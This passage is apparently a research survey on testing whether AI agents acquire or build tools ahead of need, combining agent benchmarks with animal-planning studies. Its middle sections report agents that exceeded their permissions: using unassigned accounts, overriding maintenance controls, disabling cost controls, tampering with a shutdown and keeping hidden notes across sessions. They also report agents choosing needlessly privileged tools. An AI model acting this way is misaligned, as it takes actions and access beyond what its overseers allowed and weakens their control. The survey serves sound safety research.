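Benchmarks for tool use often mix tools that are irrelevant to the task with tools the agent may need later. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026) describes a collection of 100 artificial tools. Some come from unrelated fields, such as finance, and others are premature, such as a tool for updating a calendar event before the agent knows which event to update. The benchmark tests whether an agent picks the right tool for its next step, so choosing either kind counts as an error. An experimenter studying motives has to count these errors separately, because the agent may need the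 calendar tool a moment later but may never need the finance tool.

### One tool in four situations

An agent might prefer one tool to another because of its name or description, so it is safer to offer the same tool in different situations. Suppose a date converter costs 5,000 tokens from the agent's budget and saves 8,000 on every file with mixed date formats. The agent cleans one address list and then ten more, and its score depends on the total tokens it uses. The ten later lists always have mixed dates. The experimenter varies two things:

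- The first list either has mixed dates, which makes the converter useful now, or has all its dates in one format.
- The agent either keeps the converter for the later lists, which makes it useful later, or loses it after the first list.

The agent knows all this when it chooses. It can take the converter only at the start, so that it can't wait until it needs it. The table shows how many tokens the converter saves overall and what each explanation predicts.

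| Useful now | Useful later | Tokens saved | Task-bound | Planned reuse | General accumulation | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 83,000 | Take | Take | Take | Usual rate |
| Yes | No | 3,000 | Take | Take | Take | Usual rate |
| No | Yes | 75,000 | Leave | Take | Take | Usual rate |
| No | No | −5,000 | Leave | Leave | Leave | Usual rate |

"Usual rate" means that the agent takes the converter equally often in all four situations. When the converter is useful now, how often the agent takes it shows little about motive, but does show whether the agent recognises that the converter is worth taking. An agent that takes the converter when it is useful only later is probably planning to reuse it or accumulating general capability. Taking it when it is never useful suggests habit.

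The experimenter should compare the last two rows. Suppose agents take the converter in 70% of runs when it is useful only later. If they take it in 10% of runs when it is never useful, later use accounts for 60 of the 70 points. If they take it in 65% of those runs instead, later use accounts for only 5 points, and habit probably explains most of the rest.

To tell planned reuse from general accumulation, the experimenter can again announce unspecified tasks instead of address lists. If the agent guesses that two of ten such tasks will involve mixed dates, the converter has an expected saving of 11,000 tokens, even though it doesn't help with the current task. An agent that prepares only for known kinds of work should still not take it.

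An agent may also take a useless tool because it wrongly thinks the tool will help. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) found that a simple classifier could tell from a model's internal activity whether a question required a tool, even when the model failed to act on that information. If a similar classifier showed that the model had recognized the converter as useless, and the agent took it anyway, habit would be a more likely explanation than misjudgment. The experimenter would have to train a new classifier, because needing a tool for the current question is different from needing one for later tasks.

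The closest existing experiments show how agents respond to tools that are useless or stronger than necessary. They do not test the case in the third row, where the tool is useful only later.

### A key with no door

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) put GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, in mazes drawn with text characters. The agent could see the whole maze and moved one square at a time. Its instructions were to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. In one version, a locked door blocked the way, and the agent had to collect a key by stepping on it before it could pass. The agent collected the key and reached the goal in every run.

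The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its moves that were not on a shortest route to the goal went towards it. The key also had no later use, because each run ended when the agent reached the goal or ran out of moves. This result matches the last row of the table, and picking up the key looks like a habit.

Removing the door cut the pickup rate from 100% to 17%, so whether the agent collected the key depended mostly on whether the key was useful. Only about 3% of all moves were non-optimal. The 75% figure is hard to judge without a baseline, because a wrong turn made for any reason will often bring the agent closer to a key that lies off the shortest route. A fairer test would compare that figure with how often wrong moves lead towards the same square when it is empty.

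In a third version, the maze had two equally short routes to the goal, and only one of them contained a key. The agent collected the key in 67.3% of runs. An agent indifferent to the key would take each route about half the time, unless it had some other bias, such as a tendency to turn right. Collecting the key added no steps, so even a tiny chance that it would be useful could justify collecting it. The agent reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key present and 75.5% with the key removed, a difference that could be due to chance.

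Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes overrode the goal in the prompt. If so, the pickups were a habit from training. This is plausible, but their experiment doesn't rule out two other explanations.

One possible explanation is the prompt, which was the same for all three kinds of maze. It explained how keys worked, stressed that the agent must pick up the key before it could open the door, and included an example maze with both. A model could misread this as an instruction to collect keys. The researchers had also set the model's reasoning effort to low, because at higher settings it failed to finish reasoning about large mazes.

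The agent may also have misread the maze. Arghal and colleagues trained a neural network to reconstruct the maze from the agent's internal activity. In mazes without keys, on average, 58% of the agent's wrong moves would have been correct in the reconstructed maze. If the agent sometimes represented a door that was not there, it had a good reason to fetch the key.

Small changes to the experiment could separate these explanations. If the pickup rate falls when the experimenter replaces the key with an object called "Q" that works the same way, the agent was probably picking up the key because of its association with keys. If the rate falls when the experimenter deletes the rules about keys from the prompt, those rules probably led the agent to pick it up. If the rate falls when the prompt states that the maze has no door, the agent had probably misread the maze.

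### Shortcuts that help and shortcuts that don't

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tested ten models, most of them much more capable, on more realistic work. Each agent worked at the command line of a simulated computer with policy documents, logs and tools. Every task had an official procedure and a shortcut, which the agent could discover for itself:

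| Task | Shortcut |
|---|---|
| Get a financial ledger through an audit | Transfer funds into a restricted reserve |
| Cover a shortfall in a cloud-computing budget | Take credits from another team |
| Submit a computing job before a deadline | Use a more powerful account that the agent was not assigned |
| Continue a software release during maintenance | Override the maintenance controls |
| Save an AI training run before a cost limit ends it | Disable the cost controls |
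| Submit analyses before a computer is retired | Tamper with the shutdown |
| Resolve support tickets and hand over to the next shift | Keep hidden notes for future sessions |

The researchers ran each task in eight versions. Every model attempted every version three times, for 1,680 runs, or 210 per version. The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%). The researchers call this instrumental convergence behaviour, but they use the term only for the type of action, not its cause.

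| Version | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden but useful, official route open | 4 |
| As baseline, but the agent is monitored | 6 |
| As baseline, but the rules are vague | 14 |
| As baseline, but the stakes are critical | 4 |
| Critical stakes with an existential framing | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but not useful | 1 |
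| As baseline, but the official route is blocked | 37 |

The most relevant comparison is between the two versions that permitted the shortcut. Agents took it in 17 runs when it was useful and in 1 run when it wasn't, a drop of 7.6 percentage points. Both versions permitted the shortcut, so a general willingness to use whatever was allowed can't explain the difference. In the table for the date converter, the matching comparison is between a tool that is useful only now and a tool that is never useful.

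Blocking the official route had an even larger effect, raising the rate by 15.7 points from the baseline. The shortcut was then the only way to finish most of the tasks, yet agents avoided it in 173 of 210 runs. Critical stakes made no difference, so the agents responded more to how useful the shortcut was than to how urgent the prompt sounded.

Two Gemini models produced 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut. Three tasks (the budget shortfall, the software release and the computer about to be retired) accounted for 73 of the cases. The averages are therefore a poor guide to what any particular model will do.

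Language models later reviewed what the agents had done and written in the 86 cases. In 83, they found evidence that the agent had taken the shortcut to complete its task, and in 74 of those the agent had tried the official route first. The other three cases appeared to be scoring errors. This supports the idea that the agents treated the shortcuts as a means to an end.

### Usefulness for one task is not convergence

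If agents had taken useless shortcuts as often as useful ones, that would have been evidence against any explanation based on instrumental reasoning. But an agent that cares only about the current task should also take a useful shortcut and ignore a useless one. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues acknowledge that a shortcut's usefulness for one task doesn't show that agents with different final goals would converge on it.

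The seven tasks had different objectives, but each had its own shortcut, so the experiment could not show agents with different goals choosing the same means. As in the nature reserve experiment, the agents may also have shared the final goal of satisfying the user.

The tasks were also short, and agents had no later work in which to use extra credits or a more powerful account. The behavior closest to accumulation was keeping hidden notes for future sessions. Agents did this only 13 times across four tasks, one of which was the support-ticket task, so they kept such notes in at most 13 of that task's 240 runs.

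A small follow-up tested the two Gemini models on the three tasks where shortcuts were most common, again with the official route blocked. The models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. This fell to 4 of 18 when the researchers reminded the models to report obstacles, and also to 4 of 18 when the researchers provided an approved way to record that the route was blocked. An agent may therefore take an option because failure seems to be the only alternative. Experimenters who offer tools should make it clear that the agent may take none of them and can complete the task without them.

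### Tools with more power than the task needs

A tool's privilege is how much it allows an agent to see, change or bypass. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents choose tools with more privilege than they need. In one scenario, the agent's task is to change an employee's manager in a company's records. It can use a standard tool, which makes the change through the personnel system with the usual checks and notifications, or a higher-privilege tool, which writes directly to the database and skips the checks.

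Each of the 544 scenarios offered three standard tools and three stronger ones. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that each tool could do the job alone. The researchers also removed descriptions that made the standard tools sound weak or the stronger ones sound preferable. The first call to each standard tool failed with a temporary error, such as a lost connection, but a second call succeeded. The stronger tools always worked the first time. The agent had up to five turns. The researchers counted its choice as over-privileged if it used a stronger tool before trying all three standard ones.

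The rates varied widely across the 11 models. Qwen3-8B made an over-privileged choice in 64.9% of scenarios and Llama-3.1-8B in 55.9%, while GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed below 10%. Failures made a large difference. GPT-5.2 chose a stronger tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, but in 13 it did so after trying one standard tool, and in 35 after trying two.

*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, October 2026) repeated the test with eight models and measured the effect of failures directly. When every tool worked the first time, Qwen3-8B chose an over-privileged tool in 8.1% of scenarios and Qwen3-30B-A3B in 6.1%. When tools failed temporarily, the rates rose to 56.6% and 63.4%, so most of these two models' over-privileged choices were reactions to failure. Llama-3.1-8B's rate was 12.9% with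 or without failures. The researchers did not test the five larger models without failures.

Their main question was whether it would help to show agents each tool's privilege. They added a note to each description that classed the tool as able to read, write or administer, and gave its privilege a "cost" from 1 to 10. In other runs, they told the agent to use the least privilege necessary and to retry a failed tool, or another at the same level, before moving to a stronger one. The largest effect of the notes was on Qwen3.5-397B:

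| Information given to Qwen3.5-397B | Stronger tool before trying all standard ones | Stronger tool at any point | Task completed without a stronger tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Privilege notes | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The notes reduced the over-privileged rate by 19.3 points, but they mostly delayed the use of stronger tools. With the notes, the model more often used a stronger tool only after all three standard tools had failed. The benchmark's main measure doesn't count these later uses, even though calling any standard tool a second time would have worked. On DeepSeek-v3.2, the notes lowered the over-privileged rate from 18.6% to 5.7% but raised the rate of using a stronger tool at any point from 62.9% to 71.3%.

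Parkinson and colleagues also tested notes in the same format that gave each tool's typical response time. These did not significantly lower the over-privileged rate on any model, so the content of the privilege notes mattered. They raised the rate by 12.1 points on DeepSeek-v3.2, and this increase shows that irrelevant text in tool descriptions can change what an agent does.

### Why a stronger tool is not yet accumulation

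In all of these scenarios, the stronger tool completes the current task. An agent that has just seen a standard tool fail has a reason to try a different one, even if it cares only about that task. The session ends after at most five turns, so the agent can't use the extra power on later work. Choosing the stronger tool shows at most a preference for powerful tools. It does not show that the agent wants to collect them.

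In one type of scenario in Yang and colleagues' benchmark, the stronger tools make a lasting change where a temporary one would be enough. Over-privileged rates for this type ranged from 6.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 52.7% for MiniMax-M2.7. These scenarios sound closer to accumulation than the others, but a lasting change on the user's system does not necessarily increase what the agent can do later, and the agent had no later tasks in this experiment.

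The tendency to choose needlessly powerful tools appears to depend partly on training. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to prefer standard tools and keep trying them after errors, which reduced its over-privileged rate from 64.9% to 27.0%. Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably help. It reduced the rate from 68.8% to 62.5% for one small model but raised it from 50.4% to 60.7% for another. The tendency therefore seems largely separate from willingness to cause harm.

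To test for accumulation, an experimenter could adapt the earlier choice between a narrow and a broad program. The agent chooses between two finished date converters that both work every time, but the broad one uses 3,000 more tokens. In half of the runs, the agent keeps its converter for unspecified later tasks, and in the other half it loses the converter after the first list. Suppose agents choose the broad converter in 45% of runs when they can keep it and in 15% when they can't. The 30-point difference can't come from what the first list requires, because that is the same in both cases. If the rate is 45% either way, the agents probably have a general preference for broad tools.

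### Names, descriptions and order

Comparing two converters brings back the problem of names and descriptions. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, measured how much these affect an agent's choice by offering seven models sets of five online services that did the same job, such as forecasting the weather. If a model chooses service i with probability Pᵢ and there are K services, its bias is

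δ = ½ Σ |Pᵢ − 1/K|

The measure is the share of a model's choices that would have to change for it to choose all the services equally often. It is 0 if the choices are already even and, with five services, 0.8 if the model always chooses the same one. The average for individual models ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. The same measure applied to position in the list ranged from 0.17 to 0.50, with models generally favouring services near the top.

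The researchers controlled for order by running each request five times and rotating the list so that every service came first once. An experimenter offering tools should do the same and also vary where the option to take nothing appears.

Neutral names are not enough, because descriptions also affect which tools an agent chooses. Blankenstein and colleagues replaced names, descriptions or both with random text, and found that changing the descriptions generally shifted choices more than changing the names alone. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues gave objects new names in the vault game for a similar reason. But an agent needs some description to know what a tool does, so the experimenter can't make the whole description random. It is better to write several plain descriptions of each tool, equal in length and detail, and check that the results don't depend on the wording.

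Blankenstein and colleagues also found direct evidence that training can create a preference. They trained Qwen3-8B further on about 3.5 million tokens of text filled with descriptions of one language-identification service. The model then chose that service 12.8% of the time, up from 0.6%, although the service was no more useful than before. Arghal and colleagues suspect this kind of learned association in the case of the key. The 12.8% rate was still below the 20% that an even choice among five services would give, so exposure in training was only one influence on the model's choices.

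Useless tools should also look plausible. A finance tool in a list of address tools is easy to reject, so rejecting it is weak evidence of how an agent treats plausible tools. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) includes a prompt for generating decoys that fit the user's situation and follow the naming and format of the real tools but can't help with the user's goal. For a date converter, a suitable decoy might be a tool that converts the dates in photographs, if the agent will never receive photographs.

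### Runs without the tool

The experimenter also needs some runs without the tool. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) tests models on 500 pairs of questions that they can answer from their own knowledge, with and without a related tool. A model that answers correctly without the tool may decline to answer when the tool is present, even if it rightly avoids using the tool. Adding one sentence to the instructions raised the rate of answers with a tool present by up to 45.6 points. Offering a tool can therefore change how well an agent does its current task, and an experimenter who overlooks this could misjudge how much the tool itself saves.

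Removing a tool also shows whether the agent could have managed without it. In *LLM within MCP Matters* (2026), models had a search tool, but their instructions already contained the identification codes they needed. Without the search tool, 23 of 24 models used the supplied codes in at least 98% of trials. Models that searched for the codes when they had the tool could therefore probably have used the ones in their instructions.

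### A real price

The "cost" that Parkinson and colleagues displayed was only a label, since agents lost nothing by choosing a tool marked 9 out of 10. An experiment can show that an agent wants a tool enough to give something up for it only if choosing the tool reduces the agent's score or its budget for other work. Tools that the experimenter compares directly should carry the same reduction, unless the difference is part of the test. Otherwise an agent may take a useless tool because it loses less by choosing it.

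Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Are Not Decisions*, give a simple scoring rule that includes a price. If a task needs the set of tools G and the agent acquires the set A, its score is

U(A) = 1[G ⊆ A] − λ Σ cⱼ

The first term is 1 if the agent has every tool it needs and 0 otherwise. The sum adds up the costs cⱼ of the tools it acquired, and λ sets how heavily those costs count. Suppose a task needs three tools that each cost 1, and λ is 0.12. An agent that acquires exactly those three scores 0.64. Adding a useless fourth tool lowers the score to 0.52, and acquiring only two of the three needed tools lowers it to −0.24. To account for later tasks, the experimenter can add another 1-or-0 term for each one while subtracting each tool's cost only once. A tool that is useless now can then raise the total score if a later task needs it.

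When Feng and colleagues let the model qwen-plus choose its own tools under this rule, it took too few. It acquired every tool it needed in only 39% of 67 customer-service tasks when all tools cost the same, and in 31% when costs varied. A strong drive to collect tools would produce the opposite result, though the experiment tested only one model with one prompt.

An agent may refuse a tool because it handles prices badly rather than because it ignores the future. The date converter can help test for this, because it saves 3,000 tokens even when the agent can use it only on the first list. If an agent refuses the converter in that case too, its refusal of a converter that is useful only later is weak evidence that it doesn't care about later tasks.

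## Measuring whether building comes before need

An agent that writes a date converter after finding mixed date formats is solving the problem in front of it. If it writes the converter before it has seen any, it may be preparing for later work, so the timing is a clue to why it built the tool. Comparative psychologists have argued for more than twenty years about how to interpret such clues in animals. An animal can't explain why it picked up a tool, so researchers rely on what it takes, when it takes it and what happens next.

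### The spoon test

Many experiments on animal planning go back to a story by the psychologist Endel Tulving, as Martin-Ordas explains in *What Human Planning Can Tell Us About Animal Planning* (2020). A girl dreams of a party where the guests are eating chocolate pudding, but she can't have any because she has no spoon. The next night, she goes to bed with a spoon in her hand.

In a spoon test, the subject sees a problem it can't yet solve. Later, usually somewhere else, it can take an object that would solve the problem. In one version, children saw a problem in one room, such as a locked box, and then chose from several objects in another room, including a key. Four-year-olds chose the right object to take back, but three-year-olds did not.

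### Needs that have not started yet

The Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, as Boyle and Brown explain in *Why might animals remember?* (2024), holds that only humans can plan for a need they don't yet feel. A hungry chimpanzee that carries a stick to a termite nest fits the hypothesis, because it already wants the termites. A proper test needs an animal whose present and future needs differ.

The best-known challenge comes from scrub jays, which store food. In a 2007 experiment by Raby and colleagues, jays spent alternate mornings in two compartments, one with breakfast and one without. When they could store food the evening before, they put most of it in the compartment without breakfast. Correia and colleagues fed jays one food until they tired of it, then let them store that food and another. The jays mostly stored the food they had just tired of. They would want it again when they recovered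 it, because the researchers would have filled them up on the other food by then.

In similar experiments, Canada jays and Eurasian jays did not show the pattern that Raby and colleagues had reported in scrub jays. Boyle and Brown note that this may cast doubt on the interpretation of the scrub jay results, but that differences between the species or methods could also explain it.

An experimenter can separate a language model's present needs from its future ones. Suppose an agent starts with a borrowed date converter that works perfectly, and the user explains that the converter will be taken away before the next ten address lists. An agent that acts only for its current needs has no reason to write a replacement while the borrowed one still works.

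### Apes and ravens that saved tools

In *Apes save tools for future use*, Mulcahy and Call (2006) gave bonobos and orangutans a spoon test. The apes first learned to get food from an apparatus with a particular tool. In the test, they could see the apparatus but not reach it, and they could take the right tool or any of three useless ones. After five minutes, each ape went to a waiting room, and the researchers cleared away any tools it had left behind. The ape returned an hour later and could use whatever it had brought.

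Six apes had 16 trials each and solved an average of 7, with scores ranging from 2 to 15, according to Science News' *Mental Leap*. Picking one of the four tools at random would give the right one in 4 of 16 trials on average, and the ape also had to remember to bring it back. The best orangutan and the best bonobo then waited 14 hours overnight. Live Science's *In the Tool Shed, Apes Plan Ahead* reports that the orangutan returned with the right tool in 7 of 11 trials and that the bonobo did better, while Science News puts their success rate at about half. In another experiment, apes succeeded without seeing the apparatus when they chose a tool.

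In 2017, Kabadayi and Osvath ran an experiment with ravens, which Lind describes step by step in *What can associative learning do for planning?* (2018). The ravens learned to earn food either by dropping a stone into an apparatus or by handing a bottle cap to a person. They also spent five minutes with other objects that never earned them anything. In the main test, a raven chose from one useful object and three useless ones, then had to wait 15 minutes before using its choice. Another test extended the wait to 17 hours, and a third added a small piece of dog food that the raven could eat immediately.

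The ravens chose the useful object at well above the chance rate of 20% or 25%, depending on the test. They were close to perfect in the test with a 17-hour delay and in a final test with no delay.

### Choosing what paid off before

These animals may simply have picked the object that had earned them food in training. Lind showed that a fairly simple learning model could do the same. After an animal responds to one thing and meets the next, the model updates two numbers:

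Δv = α(u′ + w′ − v)

Δw = α(u′ + w′ − w)

Here v is the learned value of a response, such as taking the stone, and w is the learned value of the object, such as the stone. What comes next has an inborn value u′, which is high for food and zero for an apparatus, and a learned value w′. The learning rate α sets how quickly the learned values change.

The second equation lets value pass backwards from the food to the apparatus and then to the stone. Lind used a learning rate of 0.2 and a reward worth 6. If the learned values start at zero and we ignore the small cost of each action, the first success raises the value of the apparatus to 1.2. On the second success, a fifth of that passes to the stone, making it worth 0.24. After six successes, the stone is worth slightly more than the dog food, which Lind valued at 2. The ravens had at least eight practice trials with the stone and 35 with the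 bottle cap, so they could have learned to pass up the dog food without thinking about the future.

Lind ran the model on the procedures of both studies, with 500 simulated animals. They chose the useful objects far more often than chance. As in the real studies, the ravens succeeded more often than the apes, because they had more training. A version of the model without the second equation failed. However, the simulated ravens did worse with the stone than the real ones.

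Mulcahy and Call had tried to rule out this kind of learning with a control in which apes were rewarded for bringing back the right tool, without having to use it. If the apes carried tools only because doing so led to food, they should have carried them here too, but they returned with the right tool in only 2 of 16 trials, fewer than the model predicted. Lind considers the result hard to interpret because the link between the tool and the food was less clear and two of the four apes never attempted the problem.

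The argument over the ravens was partly about what counts as planning. Redshaw, Taylor and Suddendorf questioned the results in 2017. Osvath and Kabadayi replied that flexible planning means making decisions about a future the animal can't currently sense, in an area where it has no inborn tendency to prepare. Lind pointed out that his model meets this definition, although it can't imagine a future event.

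Language models raise the same difficulty. A model that was rewarded in training for writing helper scripts first may keep doing so out of habit, and its timing would look like foresight.

### Crows with three useful tools

Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020) designed a test to answer this objection in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*. The team included researchers from both sides of the argument about animal planning, and it registered its plan in advance. The crows chose among several tools that had all gotten them food before, whereas in earlier spoon tests only one object had a history of success.

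Each tool worked with its own apparatus. A stick moved meat out of a tube, a stone collapsed a platform that held food, and a hook-shaped stick went into a slot to operate a dispenser. The crows then learned the order of events in the experiment with only the tube apparatus. If the tube held meat, the best choice was the stick. If it held only apple and meat was among the objects on offer, the best choice was to take the meat immediately.

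In the test, the crow looked at either the platform or the dispenser for a minute and then moved to another compartment. Five minutes later, it chose one of five objects: the stick, the stone, the hook, a ball or a small piece of apple. It got access to the apparatus ten minutes after choosing. A crow that relied on past rewards should have chosen the stick, which had earned the most food during training but was useless for both apparatuses.

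Only four of the nine crows got through training. They chose correctly in 9, 7, 7 and 3 of their ten test trials. Choosing at random among the five objects would give an average of 2. Boeckle and colleagues counted a score of 5 as better than chance, but a crow that always took the stone would also score 5, because the stone was right in half of the trials. A crow that knew only to avoid the stick, and guessed between the stone and the hook, would score 7 or more about one time in six. The 9 is therefore much stronger evidence than either 7, though guessing would be very unlikely to produce all three scores.

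The experiment shows that a crow's choice can depend on which apparatus it has seen, not only on which tool has brought the most reward. It doesn't show that the crow imagined using the tool. The crows already knew which tool worked with which apparatus, so seeing the platform could have made the stone more attractive by association. Boeckle and colleagues think this is unlikely because of the delays, but they can't rule it out. They suggest removing or destroying the apparatus in front of the crow before it chooses. A crow that is preparing to use the tool should then take the apple.

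*An Orangutan Hangs Up a Tool for Future Use* (Mulcahy, 2018) describes a similar control. An orangutan called Riau raked in fruit with a long, heavy stick, then waited a minute for the next serving. While he waited, he wedged the stick into the fence of his enclosure in 59 of 60 trials when more fruit was coming, but in only 1 of 12 after the experimenter had shown him an empty container. He never hung up a small, light stick, which he could easily hold. The study tested only one animal, over very short waits, but the comparison is a good model for tool-building because it shows whether the animal stops preparing when there is nothing to prepare for.

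### People and apes who prepare too little

Failure to prepare is also hard to interpret, even in humans. Martin-Ordas gave children and adults a container with a reward at the bottom and foil over the top. They needed one tool to pierce the foil and another to lift out the reward, and two other objects were useless. When the tools were in a different room, none of the four-year-olds and 13% of the five-year-olds chose the right pair on their first visit. Only 27% of the adults did, compared with 67% of adults who could see the container while choosing.

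All the adults eventually got the reward, which shows they could solve the problem. Martin-Ordas suggests they were saving mental effort, since they could try one tool and go back for another. In a second experiment, participants were told they could choose only once. Nearly half of the adults with tools in another room then chose the right pair, but the children did not improve.

Another experiment with children, described by Boeckle and colleagues, supports the objection to earlier animal studies. The children saw a problem and then chose between two objects they valued highly, only one of which would solve it. Children under five remembered the problem but chose at random. A young child can therefore pass an ordinary spoon test by choosing the more attractive object.

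In *Apes Produce Tools for Future Use*, Bräuer and Call (2015) studied building directly. They gave chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans wooden boards to split into sticks, each of which could push one grape out of a tube. The apes couldn't reach the tubes for eight minutes, then had access to them for 120 or 50 seconds. Depending on the condition, they needed eight sticks, one stick or none.

The researchers counted the usable sticks at the end of each trial and subtracted the "late tools" that the ape had made after getting access. The rest were prepared tools. The apes prepared sticks mainly when they needed them. Attraction to a familiar tool doesn't easily explain this, because the boards were useless until an ape split them. But when the apes needed eight sticks, they prepared fewer than two on average, and cutting the time from 120 to 50 seconds didn't make them prepare more.

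The apes may have been bad at estimating how many sticks they would need, or they may have had little reason to prepare. The most skilful could make a stick in 5 to 10 seconds, so they could make several during the access period. An agent that can write a script in a few seconds may also have little reason to prepare, so an experimenter who wants to know whether it does has to design a task in which waiting to build a tool hurts the agent's performance.

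### Four times to log

An experimenter can apply the same method to AI agents by recording four times for each tool:

- **Built:** when the agent starts to write the tool.
- **Knowable:** when the agent first has enough information to see that it will need the tool.
- **Needed:** when the agent reaches work that the tool would help with.
- **First used:** when the agent first runs the tool on real work, not counting tests.

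Steps, meaning single actions by the agent, are a better unit for these times than minutes, because a busy server can slow an agent down without changing what it does. The best time to record for "built" is when the agent starts building, since that is when it commits itself. If it later adds a major feature, that feature should have its own entry.

The lead time of a tool is

L = t_needed − t_built

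It is positive if the agent started the tool before needing it and negative if it started afterwards. The amount of warning the agent had is

W = t_needed − t_knowable

If W is zero, the agent couldn't have built the tool in response to a known need before that need arose.

Suppose a user asks an agent to clean an address list and mentions that a sales forecast comes next. The agent opens the list at step 5 and finds mixed dates. The forecast begins at step 100. At step 180, without any earlier hint, the user asks for a catalogue of birds whose names have several spellings. The log might look like this:

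| Tool | Knowable | Built | Needed | First used | Warning | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date converter | 5 | 12 | 5 | 14 | 0 | −7 |
| Trend finder | 1 | 60 | 100 | 104 | 99 | 40 |
| Name matcher | 180 | 75 | 180 | 183 | 0 | 105 |
| Photo sorter | Never | 85 | Never | Never | None | None |

The agent built the date converter on demand. It built the trend finder 40 steps before a foreseeable need, although it could have started almost 60 steps earlier. It built the name matcher and the photo sorter before anything indicated a need for them.

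When the agent wrote the name matcher, it had no sign that a bird catalogue was coming, and when it wrote the sorter, it had no sign that there would be photographs to sort. Of the two, only the matcher later proved useful. The matcher therefore isn't the best example of foresight, even though it has the longest lead time. Neither an average lead time nor a count of the tools that proved useful would show this, so the experimenter should classify each tool by what the agent could have known when it started building.

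### Reading the log

If an agent makes tools only for the task at hand, their lead time should be zero or less, meaning that it builds each tool when the need arises or later. An agent that plans for reuse should also build tools before needs it can foresee. If an agent builds tools that nothing has specifically called for, it is probably accumulating general capability or acting out of habit, though it may be guessing what the user will want next.

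The time to first use can help spot mistakes in the log. If the agent ran the name matcher on the address list at step 78, it had found a need for the tool that the experimenter missed. A long gap between need and first use may mean the agent forgot about the tool or couldn't find it.

Deciding when a need became knowable is the hardest part, as a field study of wild chimpanzees illustrates. In *Planning abilities of wild chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes) in tool-using contexts*, Musgrave, Koni and colleagues (2023) recorded whether chimpanzees brought each tool with them, made it on the spot, picked it up there or got it from another chimpanzee. The chimpanzees brought 190 of 239 fishing probes to termite nests, but only 8 of 42 puncturing sticks and none of 18 perforating twigs.

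This pattern makes sense if the chimpanzees were planning. Probes are fragile and come from particular plants, while puncturing sticks last for weeks and often remain at the nests, and suitable twigs are easy to find anywhere. But the cameras filmed only a small area around each nest, so the footage often couldn't show whether a chimpanzee had seen the nest before gathering its materials. The researchers therefore didn't always know whether it had prepared the probe in advance or after seeing the nest.

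An experimenter working with AI agents can usually avoid this problem by deciding in advance where to put the information. If a note about the sales forecast is in a file, the agent can know about the need once it opens that file. For logs of ordinary work, the experimenter can show reviewers everything the agent had seen before it started building the tool, hide the rest, and ask which later tasks they expect. The tool counts as a response to a foreseeable need only if reviewers expect work that calls for it. They shouldn't see the tool, because people can easily invent a reason for one that already exists.

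### When it makes sense to build early

An agent that can build equally well at any time has no reason to hurry. Suppose a tool costs C to build now and C + d to build once the need has arisen, where d is the extra cost of waiting. The agent thinks it will need the tool with probability p, and can't do the later task without it. Building now costs C for certain, and waiting has an expected cost of p(C + d). Building early is therefore better if

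p > C/(C + d)

If d is zero, this condition can never hold. Waiting is then at least as good as building early, however certain the need is, so an agent that never builds early may still be able to plan. Suppose a tool takes 40,000 tokens to build. If waiting adds another 40,000 tokens, building early is worthwhile when the need is more than 50% likely. If waiting adds 120,000 tokens, the need only has to be more than 25% likely.

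The experimenter can raise d by charging more for tools the agent writes during the later task, or by giving it too few steps to write one then. The experimenter should tell the agent this rule at the start and keep it the same in every version, so that it can't act as a hint in only some of them.

Experimenters can also use the formula to test whether agents prepare sensibly. They can tell the agent that the sales forecast has a 10%, 40% or 90% chance of going ahead, with d set at 40,000. An agent trying to save tokens should build the trend finder early only in the last case. An agent that builds it early in all three cases is building too soon, even though the user has mentioned a possible need each time.

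### The crow experiment with agents

The crow experiment needs only a few changes to work for AI agents. In practice rounds, agents learn that a date converter, a trend finder and a name matcher each work well on the right task. Most practice tasks call for the date converter, so that it has the best record. In the main experiment, the user shows the agent a description of its next job, which is a forecast in half of the runs and a bird catalogue in the rest. The agent first sorts some photographs, and may build one tool for later while it does so. It then does the job described, with no further chance to build.

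An agent that chooses tools by past success will build the date converter, which fits neither job. An agent that always builds the same one of the other two tools will be right in half of the runs, so the baseline to beat is 50%, even though there are three tools.

The equivalent of destroying the apparatus is to cancel the second job before the agent can build the tool. Suppose agents build the right tool in 80% of runs when the job goes ahead. If cancelling it cuts this to 10%, they were probably building for the job. If they still build the tool in 75% of runs, the word "forecast" alone may be prompting them to build the trend finder.

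The experimenter should measure the delay between the job description and the need for the tool by how much other work the agent does in between, rather than in minutes. A ten-minute delay tests a crow's memory, but a language model can reread the description as long as it remains in the context window. If the software removes old text to make room, an agent may fail to prepare because it no longer knows about the job, so the log should record whether the description was still available.

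AI agents have an advantage over animals as subjects because an experimenter can start every run with a fresh copy of the agent that has completed the same practice and has never seen the test. Each crow made ten choices and earned food for the correct ones, so it could in principle learn during the test, although Boeckle and colleagues found no sign of this. A fresh copy still keeps everything the model learned in training, so invented file formats would help, as new object names did in the vault game.

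### Agents that researchers told to prepare

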